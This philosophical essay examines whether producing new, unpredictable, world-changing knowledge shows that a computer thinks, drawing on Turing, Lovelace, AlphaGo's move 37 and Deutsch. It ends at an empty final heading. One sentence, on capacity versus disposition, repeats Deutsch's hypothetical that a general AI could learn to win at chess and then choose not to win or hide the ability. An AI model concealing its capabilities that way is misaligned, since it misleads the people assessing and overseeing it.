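# Creating new knowledge with large, unpredictable effects as a test of whether a computer thinks

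## What the criterion says and what would count as passing it

Under the criterion, a computer system thinks if it creates new knowledge in ways that others cannot foresee, and if this changes its surroundings as much as human thinking does. Most other tests that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rely instead on a performance in front of a judge, such as a conversation or a story written to order.

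The criterion has three clauses, and a system has to satisfy all of them. The first requires new knowledge, which is correct or useful information that the system did not receive from anyone or merely copy. A program that finds a proof absent from everything its makers gave it satisfies this clause, even if the proof is dull, but a program that prints a proof from its memory does not.

Whether an effect is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it and what they know, so the criterion has to specify both. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing's 1948 remark that the same machine may seem intelligent to one person but not to another who has found out the rules of its behaviour. Someone with a complete copy of a deterministic program, all its inputs and unlimited time could predict everything it will do by running it. If that person were the observer,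 no deterministic program could pass. The system's makers and experts in its field are more plausible observers.

For the last clause, an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system. If a system designs a vaccine that chemists would have found a month later anyway, its effect is only the benefit of vaccinating people a month earlier, though that may save a great many lives.

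### Turing's imitation game

The criterion competes with a much more famous test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought it hopeless to settle the question by studying how people ordinarily use the words. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In the best-known version, a machine passes if a judge can't reliably tell it from a human being.

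Turing probably did not intend his imitation game as a definitive test. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) includes a recollection that he offered it as one way to evaluate a machine, never as the way to decide whether it was really intelligent. The field still adopted it as a definition and a goal.

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks it is a badly formed question whether language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have passed the Turing test, because there are many Turing-like tests. His own answer depends on the judge. He says the models have passed with credulous judges, his term for ordinary users who chat with a model and take its replies at face value. He says they still fail with incredulous judges, who are experts who probe the model and compare it with a list of things that intelligence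 seems to involve. The list includes making plans and carrying them out, revising beliefs, caring about truth, keeping a model of the world, and more than a dozen others. Rapaport admits that his list may date quickly, and some of it has. For example, his remark that language models only react to prompts doesn't fit the agents of late 2026 well, since they work through long tasks without a person prompting each step.

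On his account, a pass would mostly show something about the judge. One of his examples is Eliza, an old program that matched patterns in what people typed and returned canned replies. A user pretending to be Hamlet talked to it. Near the end, Eliza repeated an earlier comment, which happened to appear next to a new one, and the user remarked, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" The user did come to see the play differently, but hardly anyone would say that Eliza had been thinking.

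The criterion is attractive because it makes the verdict depend much less on the judge's impressions. Whether a proof is valid, for example, doesn't depend on how charming the machine is. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) starts from a similar complaint, that programs successful in Turing test competitions fool people for short periods, partly by dodging their questions. It proposes having the machine create things, such as stories, that take a wide range of human-level abilities to make. The criterion also requires creation, but the product must be knowledge and must matter. A machine that thinks in a thoroughly inhuman way could pass, even if a minute of conversation would reveal that it was a machine.

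The criterion is much slower to apply than a Turing-style conversation, which takes minutes. The effects of a discovery can take decades to appear, and by then they are hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened. The criterion also still needs judges. Somebody has to decide whether a result is knowledge, to whom it is new, and how much of it to credit to the system rather than to its makers, its users and its training data (the problem of attribution). Eliza's conversation with Hamlet is a small example of this problem, because it produced an insight that was new to the user and unexpected, but the user had supplied nearly all of it.

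Two published positions come close to the criterion. The physicist David Deutsch, in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, meaning accounts of why something is so rather than rules or outputs that merely work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of minds and agents, argues that a mind with large effects on the world must gain a great deal of understanding that it did not have before. He adds in his 2023 essay *a strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* that a mind must generate novelty to gain understanding that is new to all the minds around it, since it has nobody to copy from.

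Deutsch's definition doesn't mention effects, but Benson-Tilsen's argument gives a reason to include them. If a mind can't have large effects without new understanding, then large effects are evidence of new understanding. This inference only works for something we already have grounds to call a mind, because mindless things such as asteroids can also have very large effects.

### New to whom, and able or willing

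The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between an idea that is new to the person who has it and one that nobody has ever had before. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, illustrates the difference with a child who makes up a joke: "Why did the baseball player go to jail? He stole second base." Versions of the joke have long appeared inside candy wrappers, but the child was still being creative if they came up with it alone. Brainard concludes that creativity requires only that an idea be new to the person who has it.

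For a test of thinking, novelty to the system looks like the right notion too. A machine that worked out Pythagoras' theorem without ever having met it would have done something impressive, even though people have known the theorem for more than two thousand years. But there are two reasons to favour novelty to history. First, the criterion requires large effects, and rediscovering a theorem that everybody already has changes almost nothing. Second, developers train language models on so much human text that it is hard to establish that any particular idea was missing from it. If no human ever had the idea, the system can't have copied it from one. So novelty to history is good evidence of novelty to the system, even if it isn't what we ultimately care about.

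Novelty of either kind is not enough for creativity. Brainard borrows an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut: an oyster produces a new pearl, but nobody thinks the oyster is creative. Brainard's explanation is that creativity has to be intentional. The criterion doesn't mention intention, so it has to exclude the oyster by requiring that the new thing be knowledge.

We also need to distinguish capacity from disposition. A system's capacity is what it could bring about if it tried, and its disposition is what it tends to do, given its goals and situation. A locksmith can have the capacity to burgle every house in the street without any disposition to do so. A goal here is an outcome that a system steers towards across varied circumstances. A chess program that reaches checkmate from thousands of different positions has checkmate as a goal in this sense, whether or not it wants or feels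 anything.

Either can occur without the other. Deutsch points out that an artificial general intelligence (a machine capable of thinking in his sense) could learn to win at chess and then choose not to win, or refuse to display the ability. An observer who saw only its games might rank it below a cheap chess program. Brainard discusses Ted, an imaginary teenager who does nothing but watch short videos, makes one original and funny video of his own, and then goes back to watching. Ted created something without having a standing disposition to create things. One success of that kind shows that the capacity was there on that occasion, but is little help in predicting what will happen next.

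Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, the philosophers Brainard argues against here, define a creative person as someone disposed to have many new ideas and follow them through. They allow that depression can mask this disposition without removing it, as a minor injury masks a footballer's skill. The skill the injured footballer keeps is closer to what the definitions above call a capacity. This difference in terms matters because the criterion concerns what a system actually does, and a system might do nothing remarkable because it can't, because it is in no position to, or because it has no goal that would lead it there.

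### Sufficient or necessary

The criterion gives very different results depending on whether it is a sufficient or a necessary condition for thinking. If it is sufficient, as being a poodle is for being a dog, then a computer that passes it thinks. If it is necessary, as being an animal is for being a dog, then a computer that fails it doesn't think.

The criterion can first be read as a sufficient condition for thinking. Suppose a system designs a battery that neither chemists nor the system's makers predicted, and within ten years the battery displaces petrol, which would not have happened otherwise. On this reading, the system thinks. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to describe something that satisfies all three clauses and plainly doesn't think. If a system has never done anything like this, we can't conclude from the criterion whether it thinks.

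Creating such knowledge can't be necessary for thinking if the benchmark is the work of famous discoverers. A nurse can reason carefully about patients for forty years without producing knowledge that is new to history or changing the world much, and it would be absurd to conclude that the nurse does not think. A defender could weaken the criterion to require only the capacity for such effects. This is more reasonable, but then a record of what somebody has done no longer settles whether they pass.

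Deutsch's account of prehistory raises the same problem on a larger scale. He holds that our ancestors were thinking all along, because a child can't copy a complex skill such as fire-making without guessing what each of the adult's actions is for. Yet in his account, cultures suppressed innovation so thoroughly for hundreds of thousands of years that in a typical generation no one invented anything. His explanation for the stasis is open to dispute, because slow change is much easier to observe than its causes. But if he is even roughly right, whole populations of thinkers created knowledge that was new to them and had almost no effect on history.

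The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether they can approach or surpass the human level. The criterion combines the two, which is another reason to read it as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A machine that thought about as well as a dog would still be thinking, but it would fail the requirement of large, unpredictable effects. Kaarel Hänni argues in *general intelligence is not that definite* that it makes more sense to speak of a scale of intelligence than of a property that a system either has or lacks. The criterion marks a rather high point on such a scale, and a system could fall short of it and still think a good deal.

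### Which human?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four standards for judging a precise replacement for a vague everyday concept: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The criterion does fairly well on similarity, since people regard great discoverers as thinkers. Its weak point is exactness. Chen warns against definitions that rely on words such as "broad" or "deep", which readers can interpret as they please. The phrase "as much as human thinking does" has the same defect, because it could refer to an average person, a gifted one, or humanity as a whole.

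The choice makes an enormous difference, because with about eight billion people alive, humanity's total effect is about eight billion times the average person's share. "Average" is also ambiguous. If a few people account for many of the largest changes, the typical person's effect is well below the mean. Most people never change the world much, and a system could match the typical person's contribution to historically new knowledge by finding a slightly better delivery route for one warehouse, and plenty of software that nobody regards as thinking has done at least that much.

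The criterion is much harder to pass if the standard is a gifted individual, though perhaps not as hard as it first appears. Isaac Newton created the calculus, but so did Gottfried Leibniz, independently and at about the same time. The world would have had the calculus without Newton, so by the definition of effect used here, his effect is much smaller than the total consequences of the calculus. A fair comparison has to apply the same correction to machines.

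If the standard is what humanity achieves together, no individual has ever met it, not even Newton. That standard would make more sense for a whole population of machines. One AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, and it isn't obvious whether "a system" means one copy or all of them. The period also matters, because if Deutsch is right about prehistory, humanity as a whole would have failed in most generations by the standard of the last three centuries.

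Turing's game has a version of this problem. Rapaport's credulous judge implicitly compares the machine with ordinary people, and his incredulous judge compares it with an ideally intelligent human being, so they can reach opposite verdicts on the same output. If the criterion is read as a sufficient condition, it should use the gifted individual, because a bar set too high only misses some thinkers, whereas a bar set at the typical person lets in the delivery-route program. If it is read as a necessary condition, the bar can't be higher than the typical person, or it would imply that most people don't think. Even a bar at that level would have to concern what people could do rather than what they have done.

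## AlphaGo's move 37: when a move cannot be foreseen

The best-known case of a machine surprising experts comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Lee expected to win easily but lost 4–1.

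Move 37 came in the second game. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes a Wired report that AlphaGo, playing Black, moved away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a lone white one in a different area. This move, called a shoulder hit, was on the fifth line from the edge. Traditional teaching discouraged fifth-line shoulder hits because they invite the opponent to take solid territory along the fourth line.

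The commentators couldn't judge whether the move was good. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months earlier, said "It's not a human move". After about ten seconds, though, he saw how it worked with the stones around it. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017), and lost the game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

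AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later superhuman program, would also have played move 37, after first making one exchange of stones. This is good evidence that the move was strong, but much weaker evidence that it decided the game.

AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022). This often-repeated number doesn't measure how hard the move was to predict for someone who knew AlphaGo well. It also doesn't go as far as the claim, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, that no experienced human would ever have played the move.

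A 1 in 10,000 chance is also less remarkable than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were still empty. If 200 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human would play one of them on 2% of turns. Presumably most such moves are blunders. Move 37 was unusual because it was both improbable for a human and good. The same is true of Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. Google DeepMind puts that move at 1 in 10,000 as well.

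### How AlphaGo chose the move

AlphaGo contained two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. The policy network gave each possible next move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate the moves in a large collection of expert games and then had versions of it play each other. The value network estimated who would win from a given position.

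A tree search combined the two networks. In the design that DeepMind published in 2016, it worked roughly like this:

1. Start from the current position and follow the moves examined so far. At each position, take the move with the highest total of two numbers: its average result up to now and an exploration bonus.
2. On reaching a position that the search hasn't examined, estimate who is winning, using the value network and a quick simulated game played to the end.
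3. Add this estimate to the average of every move on the path that led there.
4. Repeat until time runs short, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

In simplified form, the exploration bonus is $P\sqrt{N}/(1+n)$, where $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, and $N$ is the total number of times it has tried any move in that position.

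Suppose the search has made a million tries, half of them on one move with $P = 0.3$. That move's bonus has shrunk to 0.0006, while an untried move with $P = 0.0001$ has a bonus of 0.1. If average results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the search will try the untried move as long as its starting estimate is no more than about 0.1 below the first move's average. If the new move does badly, its bonus falls to 0.01 after nine tries and the search mostly stops trying it, but if it does well, its high average leads the search to keep trying it.

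So a low human probability delays the search of a move but doesn't prevent it. The numbers here are invented, but the mechanism explains how AlphaGo could play a move that had a very low probability in its own model of human players. DeepMind's engineers understood all of these steps but still couldn't have predicted the move.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She held that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. On this view, the credit for move 37 belongs to DeepMind's programmers, and perhaps to the people whose games AlphaGo was trained on.

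In his 1950 paper, Turing took Lovelace's objection to mean that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines surprised him frequently, often because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact instantly sees all its consequences. A programmer who knows a program's rules may still know very little about what follows from them.

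Turing anticipated the objection that his surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. This is true, but it gives little reason to credit the machine, since an observer who calculates carelessly can be surprised by anything. Move 37 is a better example than Turing's own because it surprised the best-informed observers available, and more careful arithmetic wouldn't have led them to it.

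Lovelace's phrase about what we know how to order is also ambiguous. DeepMind's staff knew how to order a machine to become good at Go without knowing how to play that well themselves, and the objection needs them to have known both. A critic could still credit the human games that AlphaGo learned from, but that argument is harder to make about its successor, AlphaGo Zero. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) describes how AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and learned only by playing against itself. It then won 89–11 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, 3–0.

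DeepMind still designed the learning process. Turing also replied to this objection in his paper, writing that nobody can be certain his own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by his teachers. If depending on earlier instruction rules out originality, it does so for people too.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned the objection into a test in their 2001 paper *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A system passes if its makers cannot explain how it produced some output. The system must be able to repeat the process that produced the output, which rules out hardware glitches. The makers, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources, may draw on everything they know about the system's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. Brutus, a program Bringsjord and Ferrucci built that wrote short stories about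 betrayal, fails the test because they could explain how it produced them.

But any opaque neural network seems to pass the test easily. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits mistakes one particular 4 for a 9. It does this every time, so the error isn't a glitch. Its makers can print out every number inside it and still have no idea why it reads this 4 as a 9. The network therefore passes merely by misreading a digit.

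A defender could say that the makers can explain the result, because they can show that these inputs, multiplied by these numbers, give a 9. But AlphaGo's makers can explain move 37 the same way, so AlphaGo would fail the test. In principle, a person would also fail, given a complete enough account of their neurons. The test is either very easy or close to impossible to pass, depending on how much insight an explanation has to give.

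I also think it measures the wrong thing. If a researcher later worked out why the network confuses those two digits, the network would stop passing even though it hadn't changed. The criterion does better here because a misread digit isn't knowledge, even if the network's makers can't explain it.

### Four sources of unpredictability

An observer can fail to predict a system for at least four reasons.

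One reason a move may be unpredictable is that it is random. If a program chooses among legal moves by rolling a die, nobody can predict its move, but it will play terribly.

Chaos also makes events unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start grow into large differences later. A forecaster who knows the laws of physics perfectly still can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon three months from now, because the measurements aren't exact enough. People don't take this unpredictability as evidence that the atmosphere thinks.

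Some computations also seem to have no shortcut. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short, meaningless string of digits. The rules are public and involve no chance, but nobody knows how to find the string for a new file without running the function. An expert with a pencil and one minute can't predict it.

The remaining source of unpredictability is knowledge that the observer lacks. A visitor watching a plumber can't tell which valve she will turn next, because she knows how the pipes run and the visitor doesn't. Of the four sources, only this one bears on thinking, but the plumber may have learned everything she knows from a manual. The criterion excludes such cases by requiring that the system create the knowledge itself.

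One way to tell this source from the others is to teach the observer and see what he gets better at. If the visitor studies the pipes, he gets better at both predicting the plumber and fixing leaks. A list of a die's past rolls doesn't help anyone predict the next one. If a computer's pseudo-random generator produces the rolls, someone who learns its starting number can predict every roll but gets no better at anything else.

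Several things contributed to move 37. AlphaGo's search ran on many processors in parallel, so small timing differences might have produced a different move on a second run. Working out what the search would choose took an enormous amount of computation. The networks also contained something like knowledge of which positions are good. In the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, one contributor argues that understanding the move takes extensive search but not brute search, because people had found many of the game's useful patterns over many games, though apparently not all of them. That seems about right to me. The length of the search needed to reach a result is not evidence of whether the result is knowledge.

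Observers also can't tell from their surprise at a move whose knowledge produced it. In 1997 the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue, which built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. Gobet and Sala report that he was so astonished that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years.

### Can we foretell what we shall know tomorrow?

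The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to expect new knowledge to be unpredictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that if human knowledge grows, we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. If someone could state tomorrow's theory and the reasons to accept it today, we would already have the theory. Popper used this argument against people who claimed to predict the course of history. Since history depends partly on what people discover, the people living through it can't fully predict it.

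Popper's argument is sound, but it applies only to people who don't already have the knowledge in question. A teacher who gives a pupil a protractor and some paper triangles can predict quite confidently that the pupil will discover that each triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, even though this is new to the pupil. So the argument rules out prediction by a system's makers only if the system's discoveries are new to them too.

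People can also foresee the content of a discovery without foreseeing the reasons for it. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it, though they couldn't foresee his proof. It would be odd to say that nobody could foresee what Wiles would establish, although Popper could fairly reply that mathematicians didn't know the theorem was true.

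A harder problem for the criterion is that unpredictability in Popper's sense is very easy to achieve. If a pocket-calculator program multiplies two 40-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, the product is correct and new to history, and nobody could have stated it the day before. The calculator has met the first two clauses of the criterion, which is absurd.

I think the second clause should require that the makers and experts both lacked the answer and had no method of their own for getting it without running the system. A calculator fails this test because a person can multiply two 40-digit numbers by hand in an afternoon. AlphaGo does much better, since the professionals watching couldn't at first evaluate move 37 even after seeing it.

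### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that if you could predict every move a stronger chess player would make, you could play at least as well as that player. So a weaker player can't predict all of the stronger player's moves, but can often predict who will win.

Suppose an amateur plays a professional. At each of the professional's next five turns, the amateur sees four plausible moves and gives them probabilities of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. If these probabilities are accurate, her best guess is right 28% of the time, and her chance of guessing all five moves is $0.28^5$, or about 0.17%. Yet past results are enough to make her 95% sure that the professional will win, even if she doesn't understand any of the moves. On the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into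 chances of winning, 95% corresponds to a gap of about 510 points.

If a weighted die replaced the professional and picked among the same four moves with the same odds, the amateur would predict individual moves exactly as well as before. But the die would be choosing among moves that look reasonable to an amateur, so it would probably play about as well as she does, and she should put its chance of winning at perhaps 50%. The professional's extra 45 percentage points therefore come from knowing things she doesn't.

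The gap between humans and Go programs is much larger than in this example. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives 3,900 as a rating that no human has exceeded and 5,185 as AlphaGo Zero's. If the two numbers are really on one scale, the strongest human would win roughly one game in 1,600. (That's a substantial if, since measuring the higher rating requires programs to play other programs.)

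Predicting the result requires evidence of the player's strength and knowledge of its goal. Lee had little evidence of AlphaGo's strength before the match, and he predicted the result incorrectly. The goal is obvious in Go but often isn't outside games, which makes it harder to measure how strongly a system steers towards outcomes.

The second clause should therefore let a system pass even if its results are very predictable, as long as its makers and the experts can't foresee how it will produce them.

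### Did people learn from the surprise?

If AlphaGo's moves reflected knowledge that professionals lacked, the professionals should have been able to learn some of it. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such learning in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and compared the chances of winning after each. A human move that leaves a 49% chance of winning, where KataGo's would have left 52%, scores 97 out of 100.

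The scores changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves scored 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After such programs appeared, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points. Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

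Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to very roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it's hard to see how it could explain all of it. Scores also rose among the 60% or so of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves made just after an opponent had left KataGo's recommended line. They rose between moves 21 and 50 too, when nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

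A before-and-after comparison can't establish cause by itself. The best causal evidence I know of is a natural experiment that Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The same review covers *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, in which Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained the most. So professionals don't seem to have learned very much from seeing move 37, but they improved once they could use a program to analyze any position they liked.

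Beheim's study covers a longer period and makes the change look more modest. He studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, looking mostly at their first two moves. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing at its earlier pace again. The main families of openings stayed the same, and programs trained without human games also favoured many of them. Ke Jie was therefore too pessimistic, at least about the opening, when he said after his defeat that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong about Go. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because players can keep the same openings and handle them better.

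Under the criterion's third clause, this effect is real but limited to a very small part of the world. Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in saying so, says that the victory came a decade ahead of its time. If so, the effect of AlphaGo's knowledge is about a decade of better Go. By any reasonable standard, that falls short of the work of a gifted scientist.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested more directly whether people can learn what a program knows. AlphaZero is a relative of AlphaGo that taught itself chess without human games. The team searched its network for concepts, which they represented as lists of numbers $v$, mostly zeros, satisfying

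$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$$

at each step, where $z^{+}$ is the network's internal state along the line of play it chose and $z^{-}$ its state along a worse line. In other words, a concept is something that AlphaZero's preferred plans have more of than its rejected ones. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

They then discarded most of the concepts they found. A concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. It also had to fit patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

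Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
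| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small to me. With those results and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula can't give less than about 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive but much weaker evidence.

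The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. The new puzzles may have been easier, though the team assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange, computer-like moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than a habit of playing oddly. In one puzzle a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop, while AlphaZero put the bishop where it would provoke a pawn advance. He saw only the calculations, with no written account of why this was better, and explained it himself. An earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) records his explanation that the provoked pawn weakens Black's planned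 counterattack and gives White's pawns a target. He solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

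## An AI that explains quantum gravity: what counts as new knowledge

Physicists have two successful theories that don't fit together. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum theory describes the other three fundamental forces. A theory of quantum gravity would describe gravity in quantum terms, and physicists have been looking for one for about a century.

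On stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the problem of quantum gravity to ask Deutsch what would convince him that a machine was generally intelligent. The host had asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch on a live link from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*.

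Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman's example of a future model called GPT-8. Its answers would still look like the output of a language model, but it would have actually solved quantum gravity. It could also "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes" when Altman asked whether this would count.

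Deutsch agreed only that explaining quantum gravity would be sufficient to pass the test. If it were necessary, every physicist so far would fail. Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. That is a fair objection to calling the model "general", but a machine that could do only theoretical physics would still be thinking about physics.

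In his 2019 essay, Deutsch wrote that an artificial general intelligence has no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output. This seems to conflict with his answer, but in the same essay he agreed with Turing that we will know such a machine when we see one. He denied only that being able to recognise success would help anyone build it.

Deutsch later put more weight on the story than on the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He added that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning prompts into output.

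This requirement is too strict. A doctoral student whose supervisor assigns her topic still has to think about it for four years. Deutsch could reply that she chooses many smaller problems along the way, but so does an AI agent working on a long task. A language model can also invent a plausible history of almost any discovery, so testers would have to compare its account with a record of its work. People's accounts of their discoveries aren't reliable either, and we credit Isaac Newton with his theory of gravity whether or not the story about the apple is true.

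### From a problem to a better explanation

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from Popper. On this view, people create theories by noticing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticising the guesses and keeping the one that holds up best, not by extracting theories from data. Einstein's work on gravity illustrates this process.

1. **Problem.** Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)
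2. **Conjecture.** Some astronomers guessed that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Einstein guessed that mass curves space and time. Both guesses had to fit the same observations, so the observations can't have dictated either of them.
3. **Criticism.** Astronomers looked for Vulcan and didn't find it. Einstein's own draft theory of 1913 gave about 18 arcseconds, and he later abandoned it. His final theory gave 43.
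4. **Better explanation.** Deutsch prefers explanations that are hard to vary without spoiling them. Astronomers could make Vulcan heavier or move it to fit almost any discrepancy, while Einstein had nothing to adjust.

The aim can also change along the way, whereas a Go program's objective is always to win. Deutsch describes the search for understanding as a search through a space of ideas with no predetermined objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that people invent and improve.

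An explanation differs from a rule that merely works. Someone could add 43 arcseconds per century to Newton's prediction and get Mercury's position right without knowing why. The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because the aim of physics is to understand things from first principles, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). If GPT-8 printed a formula that predicted every quantum-gravity experiment but couldn't explain why it worked, it would have created new knowledge under the criterion, but not the explanatory knowledge that Deutsch requires.

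### What did the programmers put in?

Deutsch argues against judging a machine by its output alone because the same output can be produced in very different ways. In a 2012 essay he imagined asking programmers for a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity. The programmers can't give it a list of acceptable explanations, since they would then have created those explanations themselves. If they made the discovery first and hid it in the program, its output would look just as good.

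A physicist is fairly unlikely to have solved quantum gravity and secretly given the AI the solution, since that would mean giving up credit for one of the most famous results in history. But a programmer or user could still have supplied most of the answer, and a reader couldn't tell that from the final theory.

Deutsch also argued that no known method would let programmers get new explanations out of a machine. A program could eventually find them by generating hypotheses at random, working out their consequences and discarding those that conflict with existing data, but the search would take far too long to be practical. If a theory takes 200 characters to state and there are 50 characters to choose from, there are about $10^{340}$ candidates. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{36}$.

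So the guesses have to be good. AlphaGo dealt with the same difficulty in Go by learning which moves were worth examining, and a machine might learn in a similar way which hypotheses are worth examining. Calling creativity "just search" undermines the claim that a machine couldn't be creative, but it doesn't explain how to find the hypotheses worth examining.

Deutsch's argument against learning from data has a similar weakness. He recalled seeing thousands of dates that began with "19" and not being surprised when the first "20" appeared. Simple extrapolation would have got this wrong, even with the date recorded every second instead of every day, but a system that had also learned how counting works would have got it right. Deutsch would ask where the system's idea of counting came from. He is right that more examples of the same kind don't supply it, but he hasn't shown that a system can't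 form such an idea from richer data.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the argument that we hold machines to a double standard and should judge their understanding the way we judge other people's. We don't look inside people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from their behaviour, and the evidence accumulates even though no single test is definitive. This argument is right but incomplete, because a good answer is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model, which is more likely than a person to have seen the answer before.

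### A candidate from November 2026

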